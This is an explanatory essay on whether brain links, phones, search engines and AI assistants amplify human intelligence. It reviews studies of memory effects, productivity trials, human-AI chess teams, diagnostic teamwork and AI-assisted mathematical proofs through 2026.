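Some researchers have tried to avoid speaking and reading altogether. Jiang, Stocco and colleagues (2018), in *BrainNet*, connected three people in separate rooms so that they could play a simple version of Tetris. For each block, the group had to decide whether to rotate it so that it would fill a gap:

1. Two "senders" see the block and the gap. Each looks at a light flashing 17 times a second for "rotate" or 15 times a second for "don't".
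2. Electrodes on the scalp detect which rhythm is stronger in the sender's brain activity, and a computer sends the answer to the third player, the "receiver".
3. A magnetic coil stimulates the receiver's visual cortex once for each sender. A strong pulse makes the receiver see a flash, which means "rotate", and a weak one produces nothing.
4. The receiver, who can't see the gap, decides what to do and answers by looking at one of two flashing lights.
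5. The block falls halfway. The senders see what the receiver chose and can send a correction.

Five groups each played 16 rounds of the game and got an average of 13 right (81.25 per cent), compared with the 8 expected from guessing. The software made one sender unreliable by forcing that person's message to be wrong in 10 of the 16 rounds. The receivers gradually learned to trust the other sender.

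The connection worked but carried very little information. Each sender could transmit at most one bit at a time. On average, the receiver's decision shared 0.336 bits of information with the reliable sender's message and 0.051 bits with the unreliable sender's. The system took about ten seconds to read a sender's choice, and safety rules required eight seconds between pulses. The resulting rate was roughly 0.02 bits per second, over 400 times slower than an advanced typist.

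The groups were also less accurate than the reliable sender, who could see the whole screen and needed no help. Jiang and colleagues had deliberately handicapped the other sender, so this doesn't show that linked brains must do worse. But the experiment gives no evidence that linking brains makes a group cleverer than its members.

*Toward 6G-enabled Brain Computer Interfaces* (2026), a survey of how future mobile networks might help such devices, still uses a similar arrangement as its example. It presents an "Internet of Brains" as a concept and predicts that faster networks will help make it practical. In BrainNet, though, the delays came from reading one bit from a person's brain and safely delivering it to another's, not from the internet connection.

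### Collectives made of AI agents

Engineers now also build collectives whose members are AI agents. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its Claude model had found a new enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists" (*Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, 2026). CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that biologists have adapted for editing genes.

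In *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, Constantin (2026) describes how Anthropic's scientists asked agents to search for new systems built around a type of enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. The scientists gave the agents a database of 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins. One agent planned and carried out each task, another reviewed the work, and agents opened new tasks as they went. In 21.5 hours and 949 sessions, they scored 3,564 candidate families of partner genes and wrote 19 reports for people to read. One agent, following a tangent, noticed a row of evenly spaced repeats in the DNA beside an unusual enzyme. Before reporting the find, it worked out how many repeats there were, checked whether they matched any known system and looked for earlier papers on them.

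The agents processed 215.6 million tokens. If that were ordinary English, a person working full-time would need two and a half to four years to read it. The agents thus avoided the reading limit that constrains human groups, but only by giving people a tiny fraction of the material.

The novelty of the discovery is in dispute. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding" as his unpublished work, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). He had kept drafts and analyses in a private Claude account. He doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking them, and finds it more plausible that people guided the search more than the company implied. Anthropic told The New York Times that it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists couldn't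 see them.

*Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le ha robado* (Martínez Ron, 2026) reports Mestre's claim that he described the system in 2022. If he is right, a human researcher found it before Claude was on the market, and the agents' advantage was speed rather than an insight beyond human reach. Anthropic's scientists showed that the virus copies the repeats into short pieces of RNA, but nobody yet knows what the system does or whether it can edit genes.

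People had some part in Anthropic's search, as Vinge's network route requires: they wrote the brief, chose among the reports and did the laboratory work. Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, told CNN that such systems are good at "grunt work" when experts direct them, and noted that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. But the search itself ran for almost a day without human help, and the agent that spotted the repeats did so without a person's suggestion. This is much better evidence for the AI route than for the network route, even though the agents divided up and reviewed their work as a human organisation would.

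Agents have a copying problem too, because all 949 sessions used the same model and an agent reviewing another's work may well miss the same mistakes. Adding copies lets the group search more of a database, but it may do little to improve the group's judgment. Researchers could test this by giving one agent the same brief, the same 215.6 million tokens and as many days as it needed. If its reports were just as good, the other agents would have saved time without improving the reports.

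## Whether search engines, smartphones and AI assistants amplified intelligence

Billions of people already think with the help of smartphones, which require no surgery. Musk calls phone users cyborgs, and Altman thinks the merge of humans and machines began with phones. If they are right, intelligence amplification (IA) reached the public years before any implant let people control a computer about as well as they could with a mouse.

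### Otto's notebook and the phone

The best philosophical argument for this view is in *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998), which argues that the mind can extend beyond the skull. One of its examples is Tetris, in which a player has to judge whether a falling shape will fit a gap. Rotating the shape 90 degrees mentally takes about 1,000 milliseconds. Rotating it on the screen takes about 300, including the time to choose and press the button, and players often press the button just to find out whether the shape fits. Clark and Chalmers then imagined a player with a neural implant that rotates shapes as fast as the button does. Most people would count the implant's work as part of the player's thinking. Since the button does the same job, Clark and Chalmers saw no good reason to exclude it for being outside the head.

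Their better-known example concerns memory. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes whatever he learns in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the address in it and goes too. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she searched her memory.

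One objection is that Inga's memory is connected to the rest of her mind much faster than Otto's notebook is. Clark and Chalmers answered by imagining Lucy, whose memory is inside her head but poorly linked to the rest of her brain. Lucy remembers less efficiently, but she still knows where the museum is. If they are right, a slow connection makes a phone less convenient but no less a part of its owner's mind.

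Clark and Chalmers listed four features of Otto's notebook that make his case clear. He relies on it constantly, he can consult it easily, he automatically trusts what he finds, and he wrote each entry because he had already accepted it. They thought it debatable whether the fourth feature is required. A phone's address book has all four. Web search fits less well, because it often returns a page the reader has never seen and shouldn't trust automatically. Clark and Chalmers thought the internet would probably fail on several counts, unless the user was unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting.

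AI assistants are a harder case. Some people consult one all day, but the more automatically they accept its answers, the more of its mistakes they adopt. Clark and Chalmers imagined a twin of Otto who had written "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake. On their view, the twin has a false belief and so walks to the wrong street.

The philosopher Brie Gertler divides the argument that tools can be part of the mind into a claim about processing, such as a calculator's arithmetic, and a more contentious claim about beliefs. The case for intelligence amplification depends mainly on the claim about processing. Combined with Vinge's 1993 remark that better access to information is in some sense greater intelligence, that claim makes a strong case that smartphones amplify intelligence. A traveller who has never studied Korean can land in Seoul, read the signs through a phone's camera and find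 a dentist. If the phone is part of the traveller's mind, that mind has abilities that no one's mind had in 1993.

However, the extended mind theory concerns where a mind is, not how capable it is. Otto's notebook makes him only about as good as Inga at finding museums. The theory also covers pen and paper, which people have used for long multiplication for centuries without becoming superhuman.

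A stricter test is whether people with a tool can solve harder problems or only look things up faster. Suppose researchers gave people a set of problems ranging from easy to unsolved, allowed them months, and plotted the number solved against time. A tool that only saved time would make the curve rise sooner but level off at the same height. A tool that made people more capable would make it level off higher. (Very large savings blur the distinction, since a calculation that takes three lifetimes by hand is in practice impossible.)

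### Does search weaken memory?

*Google effects on memory* (Sparrow, Liu and Wegner, 2011) reported four experiments on how people remember things they expect to be able to look up. In one, participants typed trivia statements into a computer. Those who thought the computer would erase the statements remembered more of them than those who thought it would save them. Participants also remembered where to find information better than they remembered the information itself.

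Many people took this research as evidence that the internet damages memory. The Psychologist, a magazine, pointed out that the research hadn't involved the internet, and that writing the statements in notebooks or telling them to friends might have had the same effect.

The best-known failed replications are of a different experiment in the paper. Participants answered easy or hard trivia questions and then named the colours in which words appeared. After hard questions, they were slower to name the colours of words such as "Google", supposedly because they were thinking about looking up the answers. A large replication project published in 2018 found no significant effect. Sparrow objected to details of its design, so researchers in Berlin repeated the experiment with most of her corrections. *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions* reports that their results,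 from 89 people, were five times as likely if the effect didn't exist as if it did.

Later experimenters had more success reproducing the memory result, but only when a practice round had shown participants that the computer saved files reliably. That makes sense, since people have little reason to rely on storage that might lose their files. In other experiments, people who saved one file before studying a second remembered more of the second. Storing some information on a machine apparently helps people remember other information. This is a modest form of amplification, although remembering more is very different from solving harder problems.

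Gong and Yang (2024), a meta-analysis also called *Google effects on memory*, combined 35 comparisons from 22 articles. It reports a moderate overall effect, but individual results ranged from −0.85 to 4.38 standard deviations. An effect of 4.38 is larger than the IQ gap between an average person and a genius, so it probably reflects a problem with the study or the calculation. The studies also measured very different things, including brain activity and people's opinions of their own memory, so the average doesn't mean much.

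In a narrower result, Gong and Yang found an average effect of 0.91 across studies of "cognitive self-esteem", or confidence in one's own memory and thinking, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.23 to 1.59. They suggest that people who search the web come to count some of what it stores as their own knowledge. The extended-mind view may justify this, but it makes feeling cleverer with a tool poor evidence of amplification.

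### A phone on the desk

A phone might also impair its owner's thinking by distracting them. In *Brain Drain*, Ward, Duke and colleagues (2017) asked 520 students to silence their phones and leave them face down on the desk, in a pocket or bag, or in another room. The students then had to remember letters while doing sums, and to complete visual patterns. Those whose phones were in another room did best, and those with phones on the desk did worst. The phone's position explained only about 1.5 per cent of the variation in scores on each test, and three-quarters of the students thought it had made no difference to them at all.

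A second experiment with 275 students found the same effect on memory, even when the phones were switched off. It found no effect on sustained attention. The memory effect was largest in students who said they depended heavily on their phones. Ward and colleagues concluded that ignoring a phone uses up mental effort, even if people never consciously think about it.

Other researchers repeated the second experiment with the same tasks and conditions, after registering their plan. *Reexamining the "brain drain" effect* (2022) reports no difference between phone positions on either task. Later results have been mixed. In *The mere presence of a smartphone reduces basal attentional performance*, Skowronek, Seifert and Lindberg (2023) found worse attention with a phone present, although Ward and colleagues had found attention unaffected.

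Three meta-analyses also disagree:

- Böttger, Poschik and Zierer (2023), in *Does the Brain Drain Effect Really Exist?*, found an overall effect of −0.14 standard deviations in 22 studies, and −0.23 for memory. They included studies in which people used their phones, which is more distracting than having one nearby.
- Parry (2024), in *Does the Mere Presence of a Smartphone Impact Cognitive Performance?*, analysed data from 7,093 people and found an effect only on working memory, the ability to keep things in mind while using them. Parry told Scientific American that it was smaller than earlier research had suggested, but not so tiny as to be meaningless.
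- Hartanto, Lua and colleagues, in *The Effect of Mere Presence of Smartphone on Cognitive Functions*, found an effect of −0.02 across 33 studies with 4,368 people, which could easily be chance. The result didn't depend on how researchers had measured thinking.

On an IQ scale, −0.02 would be a third of a point and −0.23 about three and a half points. A silent phone therefore probably impairs its owner's thinking little or not at all, and certainly not enough to cancel the benefits of carrying a map and a library. But these experiments can't show whether phones amplify intelligence, because participants weren't allowed to use them to solve the problems.

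### How much faster are programmers with AI?

AI assistants have a better claim to amplify intelligence than search engines, because they can do some of the reasoning. Researchers have studied their effect on programmers most closely. In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a controlled trial with 16 experienced developers working on 246 tasks from software projects they knew well. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports that the tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, although the developers believed afterwards that it had made them about 20 per cent faster.

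METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, which made the results less reliable. Between 30 and 50 per cent said they had withheld some tasks because they might have had to do them without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done that way. Others ran several AI agents at once and couldn't say how long any single task had taken. METR (2026) therefore regards the results as very weak evidence and thinks the true gain was probably larger than measured, since the missing tasks were the ones on which developers expected AI to help most.

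METR (2026) has since used records of AI sessions to estimate how long seven of its own technical staff would have needed to do the work without AI. In early 2026, it also surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and company founders (METR, 2026). *METR’s latest AI survey says developers feel faster, but value is murkier* (2026) gives the typical answers.

| METR's evidence | People | Result with AI |
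|---|---|---|
| Trial, early 2025 | 16 developers | Tasks took 19% longer (plausible range 2% to 39% longer) |
| Trial, from August 2025, original developers | 10 | 18% less time (38% less to 9% more) |
| Same trial, new developers | 47 | 4% less time (15% less to 9% more) |
| AI session records, January 2026 | 7 METR staff | 1.5 to 13 times faster on tasks done with AI |
| Survey, February to April 2026 | 349 technical workers | By their own estimate, 3 times faster, with 1.4 to 2 times the value |

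Progress in AI explains some of the rise down the table, but the measures also differ. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build an interactive chart in two hours instead of twenty, a tenfold speedup. But nobody would have spent twenty hours on the chart, and if it is worth only as much as three hours of the researcher's usual work, the gain in value is 1.5 times. METR therefore treats its figures from session records as a rough upper limit. Its survey asked about value as well as speed for the same reason, though the first trial showed that developers can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up.

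Counting finished products avoids some of these problems. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Downloads didn't rise in proportion to releases.

Much of the extra code seems to get held up waiting for people to review it. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes data that the company Faros AI collected on 22,000 developers. By May 2026, individual developers were still getting more done, but review time, bugs per developer and failures per proposed change had all grown several times faster than output.

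Scientists describe a similar problem. For *AI in Science*, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who reported that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. In a 40-hour week, that would let them do the same work about 1.2 times as fast. But 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. Although AI can suggest an experiment in seconds, running one that requires growing cells can still take a week.

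### Ability without the assistant

Someone who does better work with an AI assistant has not necessarily become more skilled, so researchers have to test that person without the assistant to find out.

In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied nearly a thousand Turkish high school students practising mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher on the practice problems than students with only their notes and textbooks, but 17 per cent lower than them on a later exam that everyone took without AI. A third group used a chatbot that gave hints prepared by teachers instead of answers. Their practice scores were 127 per cent higher than those of the students without AI, and their exam scores were about the same.

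Adults learning a new skill can have the same difficulty. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with unfamiliar programming tools. Those with an AI assistant finished slightly sooner, though the difference could have been due to chance. They averaged 50 per cent on a test of what they had learned, compared with 67 per cent for those who worked without AI. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill people most need when checking an AI's code.

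Experts may also lose skills. A 2025 study of four Polish clinics compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after the clinics introduced software that highlights possible growths. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth dropped from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The study was not randomised, so differences between the patients might explain part of the drop.

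But people can also learn from an assistant. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer support workers at a company that introduced an AI system to suggest replies. With the system, workers resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour on average. During outages, those who had used it were still faster than before it was introduced. They probably learned because they read good replies and decided whether to send them dozens of times a day, whereas a student who copies an answer may never think about the method.

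Supporters of the extended mind could reply that the loss doesn't matter. Clark and Chalmers noted that brains also lose abilities temporarily, in sleep or when drunk, and nobody tests architects without their pencils. One of METR's developers compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. This reply is fair when the assistant is always available and usually right, but weaker when people have to catch the assistant's mistakes, because doing so takes the skill they have stopped practising.

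### More capable, or superhuman?

The forecast that ordinary technology would amplify intelligence has come true in the loose sense that people with phones and AI assistants can do more than people without them. The gains are often smaller than they seem, though.

On the strict reading, users of an interface should "reasonably be considered superhumanly intelligent", as Vinge put it. Search engines and phones have come nowhere near this. The productivity studies of AI assistants don't show it either, since saving a fifth of one's time is useful but not superhuman. The customer support study is especially discouraging because it suggests that the assistant brought beginners closer to the experts, which raises average performance but not the best performance. The least skilled workers gained most, while the best got slightly faster and their work got slightly worse.

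The strongest AI systems of 2026 complicate this conclusion. They have proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so someone with no mathematical training can now ask for a proof that no unaided person could find. If the AI is part of that person's mind, the person is superhuman at mathematics.

Clark and Chalmers give a reason to doubt that AI assistants amplify their users' intelligence. They argued that an outside object belongs to a thinking system partly because removing it makes the system perform worse. In their example, Otto and his notebook can find the museum only together. An AI system, however, might produce the same proof for any user, or for a program that sent it the question automatically. In that case the ability belongs to the machine, and the user only receives the result. Since the 1990s, chess players have been teaming up with computers, which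 tests whether people still add anything to the strongest systems.

Researchers could distinguish the two readings by giving the same AI system to beginners and leading experts and setting them hard new problems from many fields. Other leading experts would attempt the same problems without AI, and everyone would have months to work. If the people with AI finished sooner but solved only what the unaided experts also solved, the loose reading would be right and the strict one wrong. If they solved problems that defeated every unaided expert, the researchers would then compare the AI users with one another. Large differences between them on problems the AI couldn't solve alone would mean that the tool was amplifying something in the person, while equal results from beginners and experts would mean that the ability came from the AI.

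## Human-computer teams against computers alone

Intelligence amplification can lead to superintelligence only while the person adds something to the machine. To measure what the person adds, researchers need to score the person, the machine, and the pair on the same task. Most studies of office workers and programmers compare people with and without AI, so they can show that AI helps people but not whether the pair does better than the AI alone. Chess has the longest record of all three scores.

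### Chess teams after Deep Blue

IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then world champion, in 1997. In 1998 Kasparov launched "Advanced Chess", in which both players consult a computer during the game, with a match against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain. He had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but with computers they drew 3–3. Kasparov wrote in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, published in The New York Review of Books, that the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. *The Rise and Fall*, a history of this kind of chess, lists Viswanathan Anand as the winner of the next three events and Vladimir Kramnik as the winner in 2002. It concludes that the teams played at a level neither partner could have reached alone. The matches couldn't show this, because teams played only other teams.

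The website Playchess ran a better test in 2005, a "freestyle" tournament that people could enter with any mixture of teammates and computers. Teams of people with computers dominated even the strongest computers, according to a passage by Kasparov in Los Thunderlads' *Garry Kasparov on the role of computers in the future of chess*. Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. People without computers were already behind the machines, three of which beat three former world champions 8–4 in Bilbao that November, as ChessBase's *Throwback Thursday* recounts. Chess in 2005 was therefore at the stage where a person and a computer together outperform either alone.

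The winners were two American amateurs with three computers. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives their ratings as 1685 and 1398. By the standard rating formula, a player rated 1685 would expect to score about half a point in 100 games against a grandmaster rated 2600, so the amateurs can't have won by finding better moves than the grandmasters they faced. Kasparov credited their skill at "coaching" the computers to look very deeply into positions. He concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good method was better than a strong computer alone and, more remarkably, better than a strong player with a machine and a worse method.

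This result supports Vinge's hope that human-computer teams would do better than the best program. But deciding which positions to give more computing time is a procedure that programmers can build into the next version of the program.

The teams' lead shrank over the following decade. Kelly reported that in a 2014 freestyle tournament, teams won 53 games and programs playing alone won 42. In a similar tournament in 2017, a program playing alone reportedly came first. Few events have matched a team against the same program playing alone on the same hardware, so the year when people stopped helping is hard to name.

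Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, has compared teams and programs by the quality of their moves instead. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, he uses chess programs to grade each move, and converts the grades to a common scale because Stockfish's evaluations run 50 to 60 per cent higher than Rybka's for the same position. Every move then counts as evidence, even in a drawn game. But the method is least reliable when a person correctly overrules a program, because a grading program that makes the same error will mark the good move as a mistake.

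Correspondence chess, in which players have days to consider each move, now gives little evidence about whether people add anything to chess programs. Its international federation allows computer assistance, and nearly all games between the leading players end in draws. The players may add nothing to their programs, or good play by both sides may lead to a draw, so that nobody could add anything. In either case, a person with a chess program now has little chance to demonstrate superhuman play.

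### When a person makes the result worse

Chess might be unusual, but *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers a wider range of tasks. It pools 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, and includes only experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. When people were better than the AI, the combination did 0.46 better than people alone, but when the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone.

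Two of the experiments illustrate the difference. In one, people detecting fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. In the other, people identifying birds from photographs were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. In *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, the designer Josh Clark (2024) concludes that people who perform a task poorly also supervise it poorly.

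This is because the person usually has the final say and must decide when to trust the machine. Suppose someone who would get 80 per cent right alone answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions with an AI's advice. Assuming the AI's errors are independent of the person's, the table shows how often the two disagree, and how often the person must pick the right answer in those cases just to match the better of the two.

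| AI's accuracy alone | Only the person is right | Only the AI is right | Disagreements the person must judge correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 240 | 140 | 63% |
| 80% | 160 | 160 | 50% |
| 90% | 80 | 180 | 69% |
| 99% | 8 | 198 | 96% |

Teamwork is easiest when the partners are equally good. If the person and the AI are each right 80 per cent of the time, settling disagreements by coin toss does no harm, and perfect judgment would raise the score to 96 per cent. If the AI is right 99 per cent of the time, the person can improve only 8 answers in 1,000 and could spoil 198 correct ones. On the same assumptions, people in the fake-review experiment needed to judge 69 per cent of disagreements correctly to match the AI, and their result implies that they judged about 60 per cent correctly.

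Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from having the AI explain its answers or report how confident it was. They found that human-AI combinations did better at creating things, such as text or images, than at making decisions, perhaps because a writer can keep one paragraph of a draft and replace another, while someone judging a review has to accept or reject the AI's whole answer. But only about a tenth of the comparisons involved creative work, and the average gain there was small enough to be due to chance.

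Most of these experiments used AI that is now obsolete. Newer systems might be better at indicating how uncertain their answers are, which would help people judge disagreements with them. They are also more accurate, so they belong further down the table, closer to the point where a person has almost nothing left to correct.

### Doctors and diagnostic software

A team can avoid misplaced trust by combining its members' answers with a fixed rule. A 2025 study did this with more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written medical cases. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that mixed groups of doctors and AI models were significantly more accurate than doctors or AI systems alone. Adding one AI model to a group of doctors helped, as did adding people to a group of models.

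The mixed groups did well because doctors and AI models made different kinds of mistakes. Their success is good evidence that a person can improve the result even when the software is strong, if somebody combines their answers sensibly. But the evidence covers only those models on written cases. If later models stop making the mistakes that doctors catch, the benefit will shrink as it did in chess.

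*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published by Gommers and colleagues in The Lancet in January 2026, reports results from the largest medical trial of human-AI teamwork. About 106,000 Swedish women were randomly assigned to breast cancer screening with or without AI. In the group without AI, two radiologists read each scan. In the other, software scored each scan for risk, one radiologist read most of them, and two read those with the highest scores. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent without it, and raised no more false alarms. No group was screened by AI alone, so the trial can't show whether the radiologists still add anything.

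The trial shows that AI improves screening, which is what hospitals need to know, but it had no group in which software alone decided which women to call back. Out of 1,000 cancers, the radiologists with AI would find 805. The published results are compatible with software alone finding either 780 or 830 with the same number of false alarms, so involving the radiologists could have meant finding 25 more cancers or 25 fewer.

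Rerunning the software on the stored scans would help, but it would not fully replace the missing group. When the software flags a scan and the radiologist dismisses it, the woman has no biopsy, so nobody learns right away whether the software was right. Some cancers missed this way will cause symptoms before the next screening, and others will stay hidden for longer. For a fair comparison, doctors would have to call some women back on the software's judgment alone and send others home without anyone looking at their scans, which an ethics board might reasonably refuse to allow.

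### Who had the ideas in mathematics?

In September 2025, mathematicians and AI systems still worked as partners. *The QMA Singularity* describes how Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, used OpenAI's GPT-5 on a problem about the limits of quantum computers. The model suggested something wrong, he explained how he knew it was wrong, and after a few rounds it produced an idea that worked. Aaronson wrote that AI almost certainly couldn't write a whole research paper but could help an expert get unstuck, which "you might call a sweet spot" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

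Fourteen months later, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the shortest total length that connects every point in a network, such as the shortest set of cables that joins a group of towns. The best earlier method that didn't rely on random choices took very slightly longer than linear time, meaning time proportional to the size of the network. Whether that gap could be closed had been an open problem for decades, and the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had spent about two years on it. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) quotes the researchers' account that GPT-6.2 Astra generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention" and that they then verified, simplified and clarified the work.

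Vinge's example of amplification was a person with a PhD and a good workstation. Khanna, Putterman and Song fit that description, but the computer supplied the ideas and the people tidied them up. Their joint result was superhuman in the sense that experts without AI had failed for decades, but the computer contributed most of what made it so.

The human partner gets more credit for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as if they had been placed at random. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's Claude in November 2026. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's letter about the work. Alpöge had the idea of combining two approaches that already worked together in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the right version of the full problem.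 After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

Alpöge's letter is the best evidence that an expert could still contribute to a major discovery in late 2026. But it is one participant's account, and nobody has reported giving Claude the same problem without him. Alessandro Maria Masullo, working alone, provides a partial comparison. He says his 940-page manuscript on a different proof has many problems and is far from ready.

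Other results that month make it less likely that a particular person was essential. On 23 November Anthropic released an AI-written proof that VP and VNP are different, and OpenAI released another later the same day. Roughly, this means that addition and multiplication can't compute a quantity called the permanent in a reasonable number of steps, although they can compute the very similar determinant. Mathematicians had been trying to prove this since the late 1970s. Aaronson thought the two proofs used similar techniques. Since two companies' systems solved the same famous problem within a day of each other, the systems probably mattered more than their operators, though both systems may have drawn on the same earlier results.

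People still get good results by working with AI in the older way. Yupan Liu used it to help prove that a quantum computer can verify answers to an enormous class of problems by exchanging only two messages with an all-powerful but untrustworthy adviser. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, says the theorem would have been one of the year's top results in complexity theory as recently as 2025. Yet days after it appeared, he had to remind himself of it because the companies' systems were settling even bigger questions. Comparing Liu's result with theirs isn't a controlled test, since the companies have more computing power and stronger models than most academics.

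Tao (2026) says in *Math 2.0* that people without special expertise can increasingly often get solutions to open problems. If that is right, the ability comes from the computer system rather than from an expert using it. Tao also points out that most problems at the frontier of mathematics remain unsolved, even after huge amounts of computation. A system might still solve some of those with an expert's help.

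Chess programs took about twenty years to go from beating the world champion to playing as well alone as with a human partner. In complexity theory, a paper whose main ideas came from AI appeared little more than a year after Aaronson's "sweet spot". The two intervals aren't measured in the same way, and one paper doesn't prove that human partners have become useless throughout the field. But the complexity theory example suggests that the period in which teams are best can be very short once AI starts improving quickly.

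### What people still add

Checking proofs was one human contribution to mathematics, and software has largely taken it over. The Riemann proof consists of 17.4 million lines in the proof-checking language Lean, according to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026). Reading it at one line per second, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would take nearly two and a half years. The volunteers who maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof within a day (McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*), and nobody had to follow the argument.

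Having a proof is different from understanding it. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said of the Riemann hypothesis, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Aaronson expects people to need years to explain the proof and reconstruct its ideas. Tao wants mathematicians to give more credit for this work and less for being first to prove something. In *Terence Tao Calls Big Tech's AI Math Proofs 'Toxic Waste'* (Faisal, 2026), he says that AI models produce answers without understanding and can't explain their proofs, and he calls for large teams of people and AI.

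Henry Cohn, a mathematician at MIT, argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) that people who lack understanding can't work out what they need to know, so they ask the wrong questions. In a recent case that supports him, an OpenAI model wrote a paper in November on how fast computers can multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. The paper also proved a result that researchers had sought since the 1970s, about the simpler task of checking whether every item in a list is different. According to *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026), nobody at OpenAI noticed this result, and two outside mathematicians pointed it out.

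The two mathematicians contributed by recognising the result, since an important result is of little use if nobody knows it exists. But the model had already proved it. A company could also ask another model to search its papers for results that answer old questions, and there is no obvious reason that model would need to be human-like. Cohn's argument is stronger when the right question depends on what people want, because an AI can't find that out by proving theorems.

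People's goals will still matter if machines surpass them at everything else. A client can tell an architect that a house must suit an elderly parent, which the architect couldn't work out from skill alone, but this doesn't make the architect a better structural engineer. Human goals may likewise determine whether a superintelligent system does anything worthwhile, without making it more intelligent.

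Human judgment probably lasts longest where feedback is slow or people disagree about what counts as success. Tao thinks AI advanced so quickly in mathematics because computers can check proofs, proofs require no physical experiments, and AI can learn from a great deal of good mathematical writing. A plan for reorganising a hospital lacks these advantages. It may take years to find out whether the plan worked, the nurses may know things that nobody has written down, and the patients and the finance department may want different results. A person who knows the hospital could improve an AI's plan considerably, but slow feedback also makes it hard to tell when that person has made the plan worse.
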